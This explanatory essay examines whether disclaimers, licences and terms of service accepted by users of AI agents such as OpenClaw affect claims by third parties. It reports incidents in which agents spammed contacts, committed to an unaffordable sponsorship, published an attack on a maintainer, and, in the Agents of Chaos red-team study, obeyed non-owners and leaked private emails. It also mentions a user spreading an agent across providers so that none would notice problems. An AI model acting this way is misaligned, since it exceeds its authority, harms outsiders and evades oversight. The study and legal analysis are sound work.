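# Do risk disclaimers accepted by users cover AI agents that harm third parties?

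## Personal agents and the risk statements their users accept

A personal agent is software that runs on an AI model and acts for one person through that person's own accounts. It can send email, make payments, publish posts and run programs on a computer, so its mistakes can affect people other than the user. For example, an agent that gets a client's address wrong can send the client's invoice to a stranger, while a chatbot that makes the same mistake only shows the user a wrong address.

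Before an agent starts work, its user usually accepts a disclaimer, a statement that someone is not responsible for certain losses. The disclaimer may appear in a setup screen, a software licence or a company's terms of service. Neither the stranger with the invoice nor the client accepted one. To work out whether the user's acceptance changes the legal position of either, it makes sense to start with who makes these statements to whom, which losses they mention, and whether they mention anyone besides the user.

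OpenClaw is a good main example because it is popular and its code, warnings and documentation are public. Its developers describe it as an open-source assistant "you run on your own devices", for jobs such as checking inboxes, coordinating calendars and automating recurring tasks. It links WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other messaging services to a program called the Gateway, which runs continuously. According to the open-source catalogue Ecosyste.ms, the code repository dates from 24 November 2025 and had 117,532 stars (bookmarks from users of the code-hosting site GitHub) by 30 January 2026.

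### How one instruction becomes many acts

An agent of this kind works in a loop. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides its workings into planning, memory and tool use. The model splits a task into steps, picks an action, reads the result, and picks the next action. Memory carries information from one session to the next. Tools turn the model's text into actions, such as sending a message or deleting a file. The user's instruction starts the loop. After that, it runs without human involvement unless the designers included a confirmation step, which requires the agent to describe a planned action and get the user's approval before taking it.

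In one example from Jin and colleagues, a user asks an agent, in one harmless-sounding sentence, to summarise their recent conversations and generate a to-do list. The agent reads the messages and lists the action items. In the more advanced version, it then works through the list, scheduling meetings and sending follow-up messages, so everyone in those conversations may get a message that the user never read.

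The loop can also run for days. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* recounts how the developer AJ Stuyvenberg had an agent manage emails with car dealers over several days and got $4,200 off the price. An agent can also act without waiting for a message. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes scheduled tasks and a "heartbeat" that wakes the lab's agents roughly every thirty minutes. An earlier OpenClaw security page warns that jobs the agent schedules keep running after the chat that prompted them ends.

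Bau Lab also reports that when its agents needed email, they installed a mail bridge, configured it and started sending, though nobody had told them how. So the accounts a user connects during setup may not be the only ways the agent can reach people. MITRE, the American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, highlights this independence in its *OpenClaw Investigation*, which describes the software as deciding, acting and finishing tasks "without continuous human oversight".

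An agent's standing instructions partly determine how much it should ask before it acts. OpenClaw keeps these in a file called AGENTS.md, which the software feeds to the model on every turn. An earlier version put "sending emails, tweets, public posts" under the heading "Ask first", together with anything else that leaves the machine. OpenClaw's later *AGENTS.md template* has a "Do freely" list that includes "anything the user asked for, including sending messages, emails, or posts". Its "Ask first" list still begins with public or outbound acts.

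The change is easy to defend, because a person who tells an agent to email the plumber doesn't want to be asked to confirm it. But much now depends on what counts as asked for. "Sort out the deposit dispute with my old landlord" could mean one polite email, or four increasingly sharp ones and a public review, and the choice is left to the model. The file also doesn't strictly bind the model. OpenClaw describes instructions in the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before the user's request, as "soft guidance only", and leaves hard enforcement to settings that restrict tools, require approvals or confine the agent to a sealed-off environment.

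### The people involved and the law between them

The user is whoever sets up and runs the agent; OpenClaw's documentation usually uses the word "operator" instead. The developer makes and distributes the agent software. The model provider is the company whose AI model does the reasoning. One company can be both developer and model provider, as OpenAI is for the agents inside ChatGPT. OpenClaw users pick a provider during setup. OpenClaw's *Onboarding reference* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and many more, along with an option to run a model on the user's own computer, in which case no outside company runs the model.

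A third party is anyone the agent affects who did not accept its disclaimer. Some are the user's contacts, such as a landlord or a colleague who gets a follow-up message. Some are platforms the agent acts through, such as a mail service or shop, which usually have a separate agreement with the user. Others are strangers who had no connection to the user until the agent created one.

Two main bodies of law apply between these people. Contract law enforces promises between those who made them. The parties to a contract can divide losses among themselves fairly freely, within the limits of consumer law, but they generally cannot take away the rights of someone who isn't a party. Tort law covers wrongs for which a person can sue without a contract, as when a cyclist sues the driver who knocked her down.

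Negligence is the tort that matters most here. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, breached it, and thereby caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm even after taking every sensible precaution. Legislatures and courts reserve it for particular situations, such as unusually dangerous activities or, under product liability law, the sale of a defective product.

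A user who accepts a disclaimer makes, at most, a contract with the developer or provider, while an injured outsider's claim will often be in tort. This difference doesn't yet settle whether the disclaimer affects the outsider's claim, since a warning can matter in tort as well, but it helps identify what to look for in the four kinds of text that users accept.

### The setup warning

OpenClaw's installer shows a security warning and will not continue until the user agrees. The original warning, preserved in a mirror of OpenClaw's code, described the software as "a hobby project and still in beta" and told readers to expect sharp edges. It said that the bot could read files and run actions, that a bad prompt could trick it into doing unsafe things, and that people who weren't comfortable with basic security should not run it. The warning then listed some recommended settings, and the user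 had to confirm the line "I understand this is powerful and inherently risky. Continue?", with "no" as the preselected answer.

A later change to OpenClaw's docs and setup code replaced that line. The user now had to confirm that the agent is "personal-by-default" and that "shared/multi-user use requires lock-down". The new warning said that OpenClaw assumes "one trusted operator boundary", meaning one person or one group whose members trust each other. If several people can message an agent that has tools, they all share its power to use them.

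Taken literally, the second version has the user confirm a fact about configuration, not accept a risk. The developers evidently still regarded it as an acceptance of risk. The OpenClaw routine that displays it is called "requireRiskAcknowledgement", and declining triggers the error "risk not accepted".

The current documentation has moved back towards the original. According to the *Onboarding reference*, a first run asks the user to confirm that agents are powerful and that full system access is risky. Declining cancels the setup, and the software records when the user agreed. People who install OpenClaw by script add the flag `--accept-risk` instead of answering the question, and the reference provides a ready-made command that includes it. In the second version's code, the flag made the installer skip both the warning text and the question, so a user could accept the risk by pasting one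 command, without the warning appearing on screen.

The user accepts the statement by answering yes to a program. The second version, whose full text is in the code, doesn't name a company or person as the other party, ask the user to give up any claims, or use the word "liable". It is more like a warning label on a ladder than a contract. It tells the user about a danger, and it matters legally because of what the user knew afterwards.

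The warning is mostly about losses to the user. Its advice is to keep secrets out of the agent's reach, separate shared inboxes, and run regular security audits. The phrase "unsafe things" is broad enough to include a libellous post about a neighbour, and giving the agent as few powers as possible would protect the neighbour too. But the warning mentions other people only as additional users who might message the agent and use its powers.

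Firms that help people install OpenClaw have added their own instructions and terms about risk. *Install a local-first AI agent*, a guide from the chip maker NVIDIA, tells readers to "read the security disclaimer" and accept the confirmation if they want to proceed. At a demonstration event, participants had to agree with NVIDIA that they were "solely responsible" for their configuration and for the data, accounts and tools they connected. This acknowledgement is a waiver, and it names NVIDIA as the party it protects. NVIDIA's list of losses for which it won't accept liability begins with lost data and damaged devices, which are again harms to the participant.

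### What OpenClaw's security pages protect

OpenClaw's short warning refers readers to the security documentation. Any mention of third parties as people who need protection would probably be there.

The early version of OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), written in January when the software was still named Clawdbot, called running an agent with access to the computer's command line "spicy" and promised to explain "how to not get pwned", hacker slang for having someone take over your machine. It also described the software as "both a product and an experiment", because the user is connecting a frontier model's behaviour to real messaging services and real tools, and said that no setup was perfectly secure. The later, longer page kept those lines.

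The people on the other end of the "real messaging surfaces" are also subjects of such an experiment, though they didn't sign up for it. The page doesn't discuss their involvement. It asks the user to be deliberate about who can talk to the bot, where it may act and what it can touch.

The documentation has since been reorganised, and the new front page no longer includes the "experiment" line. OpenClaw's *Security* page now opens with the claim that the software "ships with conservative defaults". This is fair for incoming connections and messages. A normal installation accepts connections only from the user's own machine. Most chat channels reply to an unknown sender with a pairing code and don't process the message until the user approves the sender, and group chats must be on an approved list.

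Agents' outgoing actions are loosely restricted by default. The same page states that agents with the messaging tool can send messages across conversations and chat services unless the user restricts them, so an agent that reads something in Slack can repeat it on WhatsApp. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that, in a setup with one trusted operator, commands run on the user's computer without approval prompts by default. The developers call this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself".

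If an agent runs commands without the user's approval by default, it can also take some actions that affect outsiders without approval. A command can publish a web page or upload a folder as easily as it can tidy a folder, and Bau Lab's agents set up working email for themselves by installing and configuring software.

The trust model's threat section lists what the assistant can do, including "send messages to anyone" if it has access to a channel. The next sentence warns, "People who message it can try to trick it into doing bad things". They may also try to talk their way into the user's data or probe for details of the system. Although the assistant can message anyone, the section presents outsiders only as a danger to the user.

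None of the current trust model, the *Security* front page or the *Onboarding reference* describes a contact or stranger as someone the agent's own acts might injure. The trust model comes closest when it discusses privacy between people who share an agent. It notes that, by default, an agent running outside a sandbox can read the sessions of every other agent on the same Gateway, "including other users' transcripts". The older security page likewise recommends separate sessions for each sender to stop information leaking from one to another. These passages recognise that people other than the owner can be harmed, but they concern people who talk to the agent, not someone who has never heard of it and finds a false post about himself.

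The AGENTS.md template is a little better on this. One of its red lines tells the agent not to share private data with people or services "the user didn't ask for", which seems to cover a contact's private data. Another calls for confirmation before destructive or irreversible acts that the user didn't request. Both protect outsiders only when the user hasn't asked for the act in question.

This is partly because these are security documents, and security engineers ask how an attacker gets in. The stated scope of OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* is adversarial threats to the platform and to ClawHub, the marketplace for add-ons. An agent that misreads an honest email and sends an insulting reply is outside that scope because there is no adversary. Jin and colleagues borrow a useful distinction from earlier work between threats to the agent and threats through the agent. They include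 unauthorised message sending among an attacker's possible destructive goals, but that still involves an attacker, so an agent's plain mistake needs a further category.

The same habit shapes what counts as a flaw. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, cites a tally of over 400 software vulnerabilities recorded in OpenClaw by late April 2026, including more than 100 of high severity and more than ten critical; the developers have since fixed many. In prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker writes a message or web page that manipulates the model into doing something its user never wanted. Under the trust model, maintainers close reports of attacks that rely on prompt injection alone, without bypassing a policy, login or sandbox, and take no action. The trust model describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". This is a defensible way to sort bug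 reports, but it means that a serious harm to a third party may involve nothing the project would classify as a defect. An injured person's lawyer would then have to argue over what counts as one.

### The "as is" licence

OpenClaw's code comes under the MIT licence, a short standard text that many open-source projects use. It lets anyone with a copy use, change and redistribute the software for free. It also states, in capital letters, that the software is provided "as is", without warranty of any kind, and that the authors and copyright holders shall not be liable for "any claim, damages or other liability" arising from the software or its use, whether in contract, tort or otherwise.

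The agreement, if it is one, is between the copyright holders and anyone who takes a copy. Nobody has to click anything, and many OpenClaw users will never have opened the file.

The licence excludes liability for all losses, whereas the setup warning covers only files and secrets. The licence is also the only OpenClaw text that mentions tort. It doesn't name third parties, but the clause specifies whom it protects without specifying whose claims it excludes. Read literally, "any claim" includes one by a stranger who never downloaded the software, though on ordinary contract principles it is doubtful that a licence can exclude such a person's claim.

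A second gap, which users may not expect, is that the clause protects authors and copyright holders but not people who merely run the agent. Accepting the licence therefore gives users no defence against claims from the people their agent emails.

### The terms of a hosted service

Many people will never install an agent themselves but will use one that a company runs for them. In that case, the text they accept is a real contract between named parties.

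The 13 November version of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) has a section on "dots and related agentic features". *Apps Used At Own Risk*, from the terms tracker ConductAtlas, describes dots as autonomous agents and records that the section's user responsibilities were added on 30 September 2026. The user decides what access, authority and instructions the agents get, and is "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf". The user must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including setting limits and "reviewing actions and communications". For payments, the user is responsible for the transactions, must monitor the accounts, and must promptly report any errors to the bank or payment provider.

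The oversight clause makes users responsible for reviewing the agent's communications, even though people use an agent so that they don't have to read every message. It doesn't specify whether they must do this before a message is sent, when a review could still prevent harm, or afterwards. It sensibly scales the duty to the stakes, since a letter to a creditor needs more attention than a restaurant booking. The clause also doesn't specify who the "potential consequences" are for. The phrase could include consequences for other people, which is the closest the section comes to addressing third parties.

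OpenAI's contract makes users "responsible" for the transactions, a weaker word than in ConductAtlas's summary of the change, which says users "are liable". The contract's section on custom versions of ChatGPT makes the builder solely responsible "as between you and OpenAI". The section on agents lacks that phrase, but a two-party contract can hardly mean much more. It sets out the responsibilities of OpenAI and the user towards each other. It contains no promise to the creditor who got the wrong letter, and it cannot by itself determine what that creditor may claim, or from whom.

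Under other sections of the terms, a user who lets ChatGPT act on an outside website through an app, for instance to request a restaurant table, does so "at your own risk" and is solely responsible for those acts. Features in testing are provided "as-is". ConductAtlas found "own risk" clauses on 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks, including those of the retailer Target and the car maker Ford. Companies wrote such clauses for customers who follow a link to someone else's website, where the customer is the one likely to be harmed. "Your own risk" describes only part of the risk of using an agent, because an agent can also harm third parties.

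In April 2026, the research project Loyal Agents collected the consumer terms that other large providers set for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and sorted them by how they treat duties owed to the user.

| Provider and consumer product | Date of terms | How the terms place risk on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude | 8 October 2025 | User is responsible for inputs and actions and should confirm outputs independently; service comes "as is"; liability cap |
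| OpenAI: ChatGPT | 1 January 2026 | User bears the risk of using outputs and of treating them as professional advice |
| Google: Gemini | 22 May 2024 | User is responsible for the account; service comes "as is"; no professional advice; liability cap of $200 or twelve months' fees, whichever is greater |
| xAI: Grok | 10 April 2026 | Use at the user's sole risk; service comes "as is"; liability cap of $100 or the fees paid, whichever is greater; limits on high-stakes automation |

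All four fell into the same class, which Loyal Agents calls implicit risk allocation. The terms shift the risk of relying on the product, and of acting on it, towards the user, without openly denying that the provider owes any loyalty. Paying for a subscription made no material difference. The express denials were in business contracts. OpenAI's agreement for companies says the two sides "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors", and xAI's enterprise terms have a similar clause. "Agent" here has the older legal meaning of someone who acts for another person and can bind them, so such a clause concerns the relationship between the provider and its customer, not outsiders.

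The providers' terms on agents' actions differ more than the single label suggests. OpenAI's section of September 2026, which postdates the comparison, deals with agents directly. The project reads Anthropic's terms as making the user responsible for actions in general. Google applies its general terms of service, supplemented by notices for Gemini about accuracy and confidentiality. xAI's consumer terms prohibit outright "taking unauthorized actions on behalf of others" and "high-stakes automated decisions" that affect safety, legal or material rights, or well-being.

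That xAI prohibition is the only item in the comparison that plainly concerns other people's interests, but it is still a promise the user makes to xAI. If an agent running on Grok wrongly cancels someone's tenancy, xAI can point out that the user broke the rules, but that may not help the tenant.

A liability cap limits only what the user can recover from the company under their contract. Suppose a fault on xAI's side leads an agent to lose $5,000 belonging to someone on the free tier of Grok. The cap would limit that user's recovery to $100, unless consumer law allowed more. If the money belonged to the user's sister instead, the $100 limit would come from a contract she never agreed to.

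Loyal Agents also has a category for terms in which a provider volunteers duties of loyalty, care or confirmation towards the user. None of the four consumer products was in it, though the project notes that a company building an agent on someone else's model could add such promises to its own customer agreement. A duty to confirm before acting would also help third parties, since a message the user reads first is less likely to be disastrous. Loyalty alone might not help them, because an agent that is loyal to its user could still treat the landlord badly.

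### The indemnity

An indemnity is a promise by one party to repay another for claims that third parties bring. It is the only one of the four types that has to mention third parties, because their claims trigger it.

A provider can also agree to indemnify its customers. Under its *Service terms*, OpenAI must cover claims that its models' output infringed someone's intellectual property if the claim is against an enterprise customer or a customer using the API, the interface through which programmers use the models. The protection doesn't apply if the customer knew or should have known that the output infringed, ignored the safety features OpenAI provided, or combined the output with somebody else's product. Features in testing and the tool that creates synthetic voices carry no indemnity.

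OpenAI designed this promise for a model that produces text and images, with claims by copyright owners in mind, and it fits an agent badly. A contact who loses money because of a mistaken payment, or a stranger whom a post defames, has no intellectual property claim, so even a business customer could not make OpenAI cover the loss under these clauses. The section on dots offers individual users no indemnity, and they take on responsibility for what the dots do.

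Companies also include the reverse promise, an indemnity under which the user must repay the company if an outsider sues it over something the user did with the service. This can be the harshest clause for someone using an agent, who could owe the provider's damages and legal costs over an email they never saw. But the indemnity matters only because the outsider can sue the company and might win, and it determines only who pays afterwards.

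## What agents have done to contacts, platforms and strangers

An outsider's claim depends first on what the agent did and what the outsider lost. The best-documented incidents date from January and February 2026, when OpenClaw was less than three months old. One agent flooded its user's contacts with messages, another promised a Swiss businessman money that its user didn't have, and a third published an attack on a stranger. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any of these outsiders had accepted a disclaimer. Much of the evidence comes from the users, and some of it is limited.

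### Messages to Chris Boyd's contacts

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began experimenting with the AI agent OpenClaw at the end of January. According to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg News story, he first had it email him a news digest at 5.30 every morning. That task could hardly hurt anyone else, but Boyd then gave the agent access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. By his account, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed "random contacts".

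The story doesn't record what Boyd had asked the agent to do with iMessage, so it's unclear whether the software misread an instruction or sent the messages without one. He blamed the product, calling it "half-baked", and wrote his own security patches for it. His wife and contacts lost time and were annoyed, but nobody reported losing money.

Boyd presumably agreed to OpenClaw's setup warning, since the installer required it, but his wife and contacts were never shown it. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Bloomberg that the main security breaches come from users who don't read its guidelines, and that the project is "meant for tech savvy people that know what they are doing". That may be a reasonable reply to Boyd, but it is a poor one to his contacts, who had no guidelines to read and may not have known he was running an agent.

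The evidence is Boyd's on-the-record account, given under his own name. Bloomberg quotes no recipient or message log. Steinberger disputed the charge that he had released the software too early, but the story doesn't report him disputing Boyd's account of the messages. The basic facts are probably right, but the number of contacts affected and the content of the messages remain unknown.

An outsider who takes over an agent could also harm the user's contacts. Many users have left OpenClaw's administrative web page open to the internet. In Krebs on Security (2026), Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), warns that anyone who finds a badly configured page can read the passwords and keys the agent uses, impersonate the user to contacts, and insert messages into ongoing conversations. He was describing what an attacker could do, not an attack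 on a particular person. In the Bloomberg story, a manager at the security firm Armis says intruders have breached the firm's customers through OpenClaw, but he gives no details.

Some users accept that their agents will make mistakes. Kyle Wild, a software engineer in Berkeley, lets an agent text friends, colleagues and restaurants. "Mistakes are going to happen," he told the New York Times, comparing the agent to a human employee. He can accept that risk for himself, but the mistakes also affect the people his agent texts.

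### A sponsorship deal in Davos

Wild's remark appeared in a March 2026 New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *AI agents* (2026), about a more expensive mistake. One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny San Francisco startup, asked his agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He was using Tasklet, a commercial product from the startup Shortwave, not OpenClaw. While he slept, the agent searched the internet for people connected with the event, texted them, and tried to negotiate a speaking slot or at least some meetings over coffee. It succeeded after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, but as part of the deal it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship.

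Heyneman couldn't pay. When he told the organisers, they threatened to bar him from the event, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) to attend.

The article gives a figure only for the user's loss. Someone on the other side of the deal expected 24,000 francs and didn't get it, but the article doesn't report whether the businessman or the organisers turned away another sponsor or spent anything in reliance on the deal. If they did, they suffered pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury or damaged property. Otherwise, they lost some time and a prospective sponsor. Whether the promise bound Heyneman is a separate question of contract law.

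It's also hard to tell how far the agent exceeded its authority. The Times reports that the deal went against Heyneman's "original instructions" but doesn't print them. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a legal paper on responsibility for agents, treats access to Davos as authorised and the large payment as unauthorised. Yao concedes, though, that when a user approves broad outreach, ordinary language about the scope of permission can support either reading. "Get me into Davos, whatever it takes" would give an agent much more latitude than "ask whether they have a free slot". The paper takes its facts from the Times, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Yao lists the records a court would want, including the instruction, the negotiation transcript and any approval the user gave. The Times prints none of these and quotes nobody from the Swiss side.

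The terms Heyneman had accepted from Tasklet don't appear in either account. Andrew Lee, who founded Shortwave, told the Times that one option is to let a bot draft any number of emails but prevent it from sending any "without checking with you first". With that confirmation step, Heyneman would have found the offer still unsent in the morning. Lee has also told CBS News that he isn't comfortable letting agents shop, and that "as a business, we don't recommend that".

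### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh had no connection with the user whose agent attacked him, whereas Boyd's contacts knew Boyd and the Swiss businessman had chosen to negotiate. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Maintainers review pull requests, which is GitHub's term for changes that other people propose to a project's code.

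In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun and the GitHub account crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request with a small speed improvement. Shambaugh closed it. The project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code, and had reserved this task for beginners. The agent replied, "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026), and linked to a blog post accusing Shambaugh by name of "gatekeeping".

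Shambaugh reconstructed the events in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. With a reader's help, he collected the account's GitHub activity and found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. He reports that the attack appeared about eight hours in, and the post's URL contains the date 11 February. The agent published an apology within those 59 hours, but the attack stayed online.

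The agent then kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it. The user came forward anonymously six days after the attack, but never explained why they had kept the agent running until then. Shambaugh asked the user to shut it down. By the time he published the user's account of what happened on 19 February, crabby-rathbun was no longer active on GitHub.

#### The user's account

The user described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Its job was to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes and respond to comments. It was also supposed to blog frequently, so that the user could read the posts instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the user usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The user denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.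 When the agent later passed on the angry reactions, the user replied only "you should act more professional".

This permission was much broader than the one Heyneman apparently gave. The agent's task included publishing blog posts and answering maintainers. The user had not asked for a personal attack, but had told the agent not to check before replying.

The user also released the agent's SOUL.md, the file where OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" if it was right. Its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. It contained no instructions to attack people. An agent can edit this file, and the user claimed not to know when the lines about standing firm and championing free speech had appeared.

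The user ran the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the rest of the user's system, and gave it its own accounts, so it couldn't leak the user's personal data. These precautions followed OpenClaw's setup warning but did nothing to protect Shambaugh. The user also rotated between models from several companies so that no single provider could see everything the agent was doing, which made providers less likely to notice a problem.

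#### How far the evidence goes

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the user ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. The activity pattern is good evidence against a human posing as an agent, since few people file code changes around the clock for 59 hours. It's weaker evidence against the user's involvement, because the user could have sent the agent a message at any point during that time. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that it would also be trivial to prompt one to do it.

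The user's story is unverified, and the user had good reason to play down their involvement. The GitHub record is the only public log. The Shamblog quotes the user as writing "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding denials suggest that a "not" is missing. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the user's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

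#### What Shambaugh lost

Shambaugh lost hours that day writing a reply. The damage to his reputation is harder to measure. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that AI had invented and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article and its reporter apologised. The newsroom was responsible for that error, but there would have been no story to cover without the agent's post.

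Shambaugh called the attack defamatory in his blog posts, but in a 9 March interview with Weiss, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he said he didn't consider the post libellous. He said the untrue parts weren't "materially defaming" and some of the damaging parts were technically true. The post hadn't bothered him personally. He worried more about people who might read it and believe it, and about later targets with less technical knowledge. Shambaugh is an engineer, not a lawyer, and a court might disagree with him. Still, the best-known case of an agent harming a stranger may not have given the stranger grounds to sue.

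If he wanted to sue, he would first have to find the user. He told Weiss that this would take a subpoena (a court-backed demand for information) to GitHub for an email address, another to the email provider, and perhaps more after that.

### Maintainers and platforms

Shambaugh was enforcing a rule that matplotlib had adopted because of a wider problem. His first post on the affair, quoted in jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), describes a "surge in low quality contributions enabled by coding agents" that strains maintainers' ability to keep up with reviews. Matplotlib gets about 130 million downloads a month, but its reviewers are volunteers.

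Shambaugh told Weiss that his project had always received some poor contributions, and that there were now "several times more — at least", though this was his impression and not a count. He said that most still came from people using chatbots or agents to write code, and that agents contributing by themselves were new. Personal agents therefore account for an unknown and probably small part of the increase he had seen by March.

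A single unwanted contribution can waste more of a project's time than it takes to reject. Shambaugh had found the speed improvement himself, and he spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than he would have needed to make the change, because he wanted a beginner to learn from it. That effort is wasted if an agent takes the task. After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the improvement was too fragile to include in any case.

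GitHub is also affected because it hosts the account. Handling complaints, keeping records and perhaps answering a subpoena may cost a platform more than the extra traffic from one busy agent. Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record of what happened.

Willison recalls that in December 2025 AI Village, a public experiment with groups of AI agents, began spamming prominent open-source developers with time-wasting "acts of kindness". The recipients' loss was similar to that of Boyd's contacts, but an organisation was running the agents, not an individual who had set up an assistant. Intrusions by models under test at AI laboratories differ from both cases because the laboratory runs the model itself and no user has accepted any risk on its behalf.

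### The *Agents of Chaos* experiment

These incidents became public because somebody complained or gave an interview. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for failures in a setting they could observe. For *Agents of Chaos*, they ran six OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory environment for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Each agent had a virtual machine, could use email and the chat service Discord, and could run any command, with no restrictions on its tools. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on the model Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

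In the paper, an agent's "owner" is the person who controls it, which corresponds to the user here, and everyone else is a "non-owner". One aim was to find out whether non-owners could get an agent to work for them, and mostly they could. The agents Doug and Mira ran commands, listed files and transferred data for a non-owner, even when the request had no evident purpose and didn't benefit their owner. The requests they refused were mainly ones that looked suspicious. When a tester asked Doug to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug refused but disclosed the owner's private email address in the process.

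#### Other people's emails

Some failures exposed people who weren't in the conversation. One tester accused an agent, Ash, of breaching privacy, and Ash apologised. The tester then said time was running out and asked for a list of all emails since the previous day, in an exact format. Ash returned 124 records with senders' addresses and subject lines. Most of the records had nothing to do with the tester. After another request, Ash handed over the full text of nine unrelated emails.

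In another test, the researchers invented an owner for Jarvis and planted his Social Security number, bank account number and medical details in ordinary-looking emails. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when a tester asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it unredacted. The same mailbox held a message revealing a personal secret about one of the researchers. When the tester asked Jarvis to check whether it had left anything out, it returned a longer list of 18 conversations, including that one. Anyone who writes to a person who uses an agent runs a similar risk, whatever warning the user accepted.

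Ash also damaged its owner's property at a non-owner's request. A tester gave it a fictional password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After the tester pressed it repeatedly, it wiped its own email setup instead, a step she had approved twice. The email remained on the mail provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall Ash's mail by hand. When the owner asked for a public summary of the day, Ash published a post that revealed the secret's existence.

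The paper's eleven main cases also include a tester impersonating an owner and libellous claims shared among agents. The agents resisted in some other tests, for example by refusing to help forge the sender of an email.

#### Why it can't measure frequency

Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example, not to estimate how often they do. The testers were experts trying to cause trouble, and the agents had very broad permissions. Unlike Boyd's contacts or Shambaugh, the testers had volunteered. Some of the private data was invented. The software was at an early stage, and the researchers upgraded it partway through the study.

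The agents also relied on people, who initiated most of their actions. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act alone. They usually needed a lot of human help to get email working, and those that set it up themselves were exceptions. An ordinary user's agent may face fewer determined manipulators than these did, but it may also have many more real contacts and nobody watching it closely. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

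The press reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm either, because nobody knows how many people were running agents with access to their messages in early 2026, or how many minor harms went unreported. For example, someone who gets a strange text from a friend may never find out that an agent sent it.

The table lists the outsiders' losses and whether anyone could reverse them. It leaves out losses that fell only on users, such as Heyneman's payment and Ash's mailbox.

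| Victim | What the agent did | Type of loss | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd's wife and other contacts | Sent floods of unwanted messages, by Boyd's account | Time and annoyance | Boyd could stop new messages but not take back the old ones |
| Swiss businessman and Davos organisers | Agreed to a sponsorship that the user couldn't pay for | Time and an expected 24,000 francs; no further loss reported | Largely reversible, unless they had already turned away another sponsor or spent money |
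| Scott Shambaugh | Published a personal attack | Reputation, and hours spent replying | Partly reversible; his reply reached many readers, but others had already believed the attack |
| matplotlib's maintainers | Submitted code against the project's rules | Volunteers' time and a task meant for a beginner | They could reject the code but not recover the time |
| Developers whom AI Village contacted | Sent unrequested "acts of kindness" | Time | Irreversible, but small for each person |
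| People whose emails Ash and Jarvis disclosed | Gave a non-owner their addresses or messages | Privacy, though some of the data was invented | Irreversible once someone has read the message |

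## Assumption of risk and whose consent counts

If one of these outsiders sued, the developer or the user might cite the warning that the user accepted. Such acceptance gets its legal force from assumption of risk, a defence that defeats or reduces an injured person's claim because that person knowingly accepted the danger. American courts have applied it since the 1840s, first against injured workers and later against skiers, baseball spectators and people on fairground rides.

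### What the defendant must prove

Once the injured person has established a negligence claim, the defendant can raise assumption of risk, and usually has the burden of proving it. *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Stein, 2022) lists four elements: the injured person knew the facts that made the situation dangerous, knew that it was dangerous, appreciated the nature and extent of the danger, and voluntarily exposed themselves to it. *California's No-Duty-for-Sports Regime* (Ursin, 2008) quotes a judge's shorter version, the plaintiff's voluntary acceptance of "a specific, known and appreciated risk".

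Most courts ask what this particular person understood, not what a sensible person would have. Stein cites two early electricity cases. In 1909 a Montana court found that a carpenter killed by a shock had not assumed the risk, because he was not an electrician and didn't know the work was unsafe. Ten years later, a North Carolina court found that an electrician with over a decade's experience had assumed the risk. By this test, a security engineer who studied OpenClaw's warning accepted more risk than a beginner who pasted in the `--accept-risk` command and never saw the warning.

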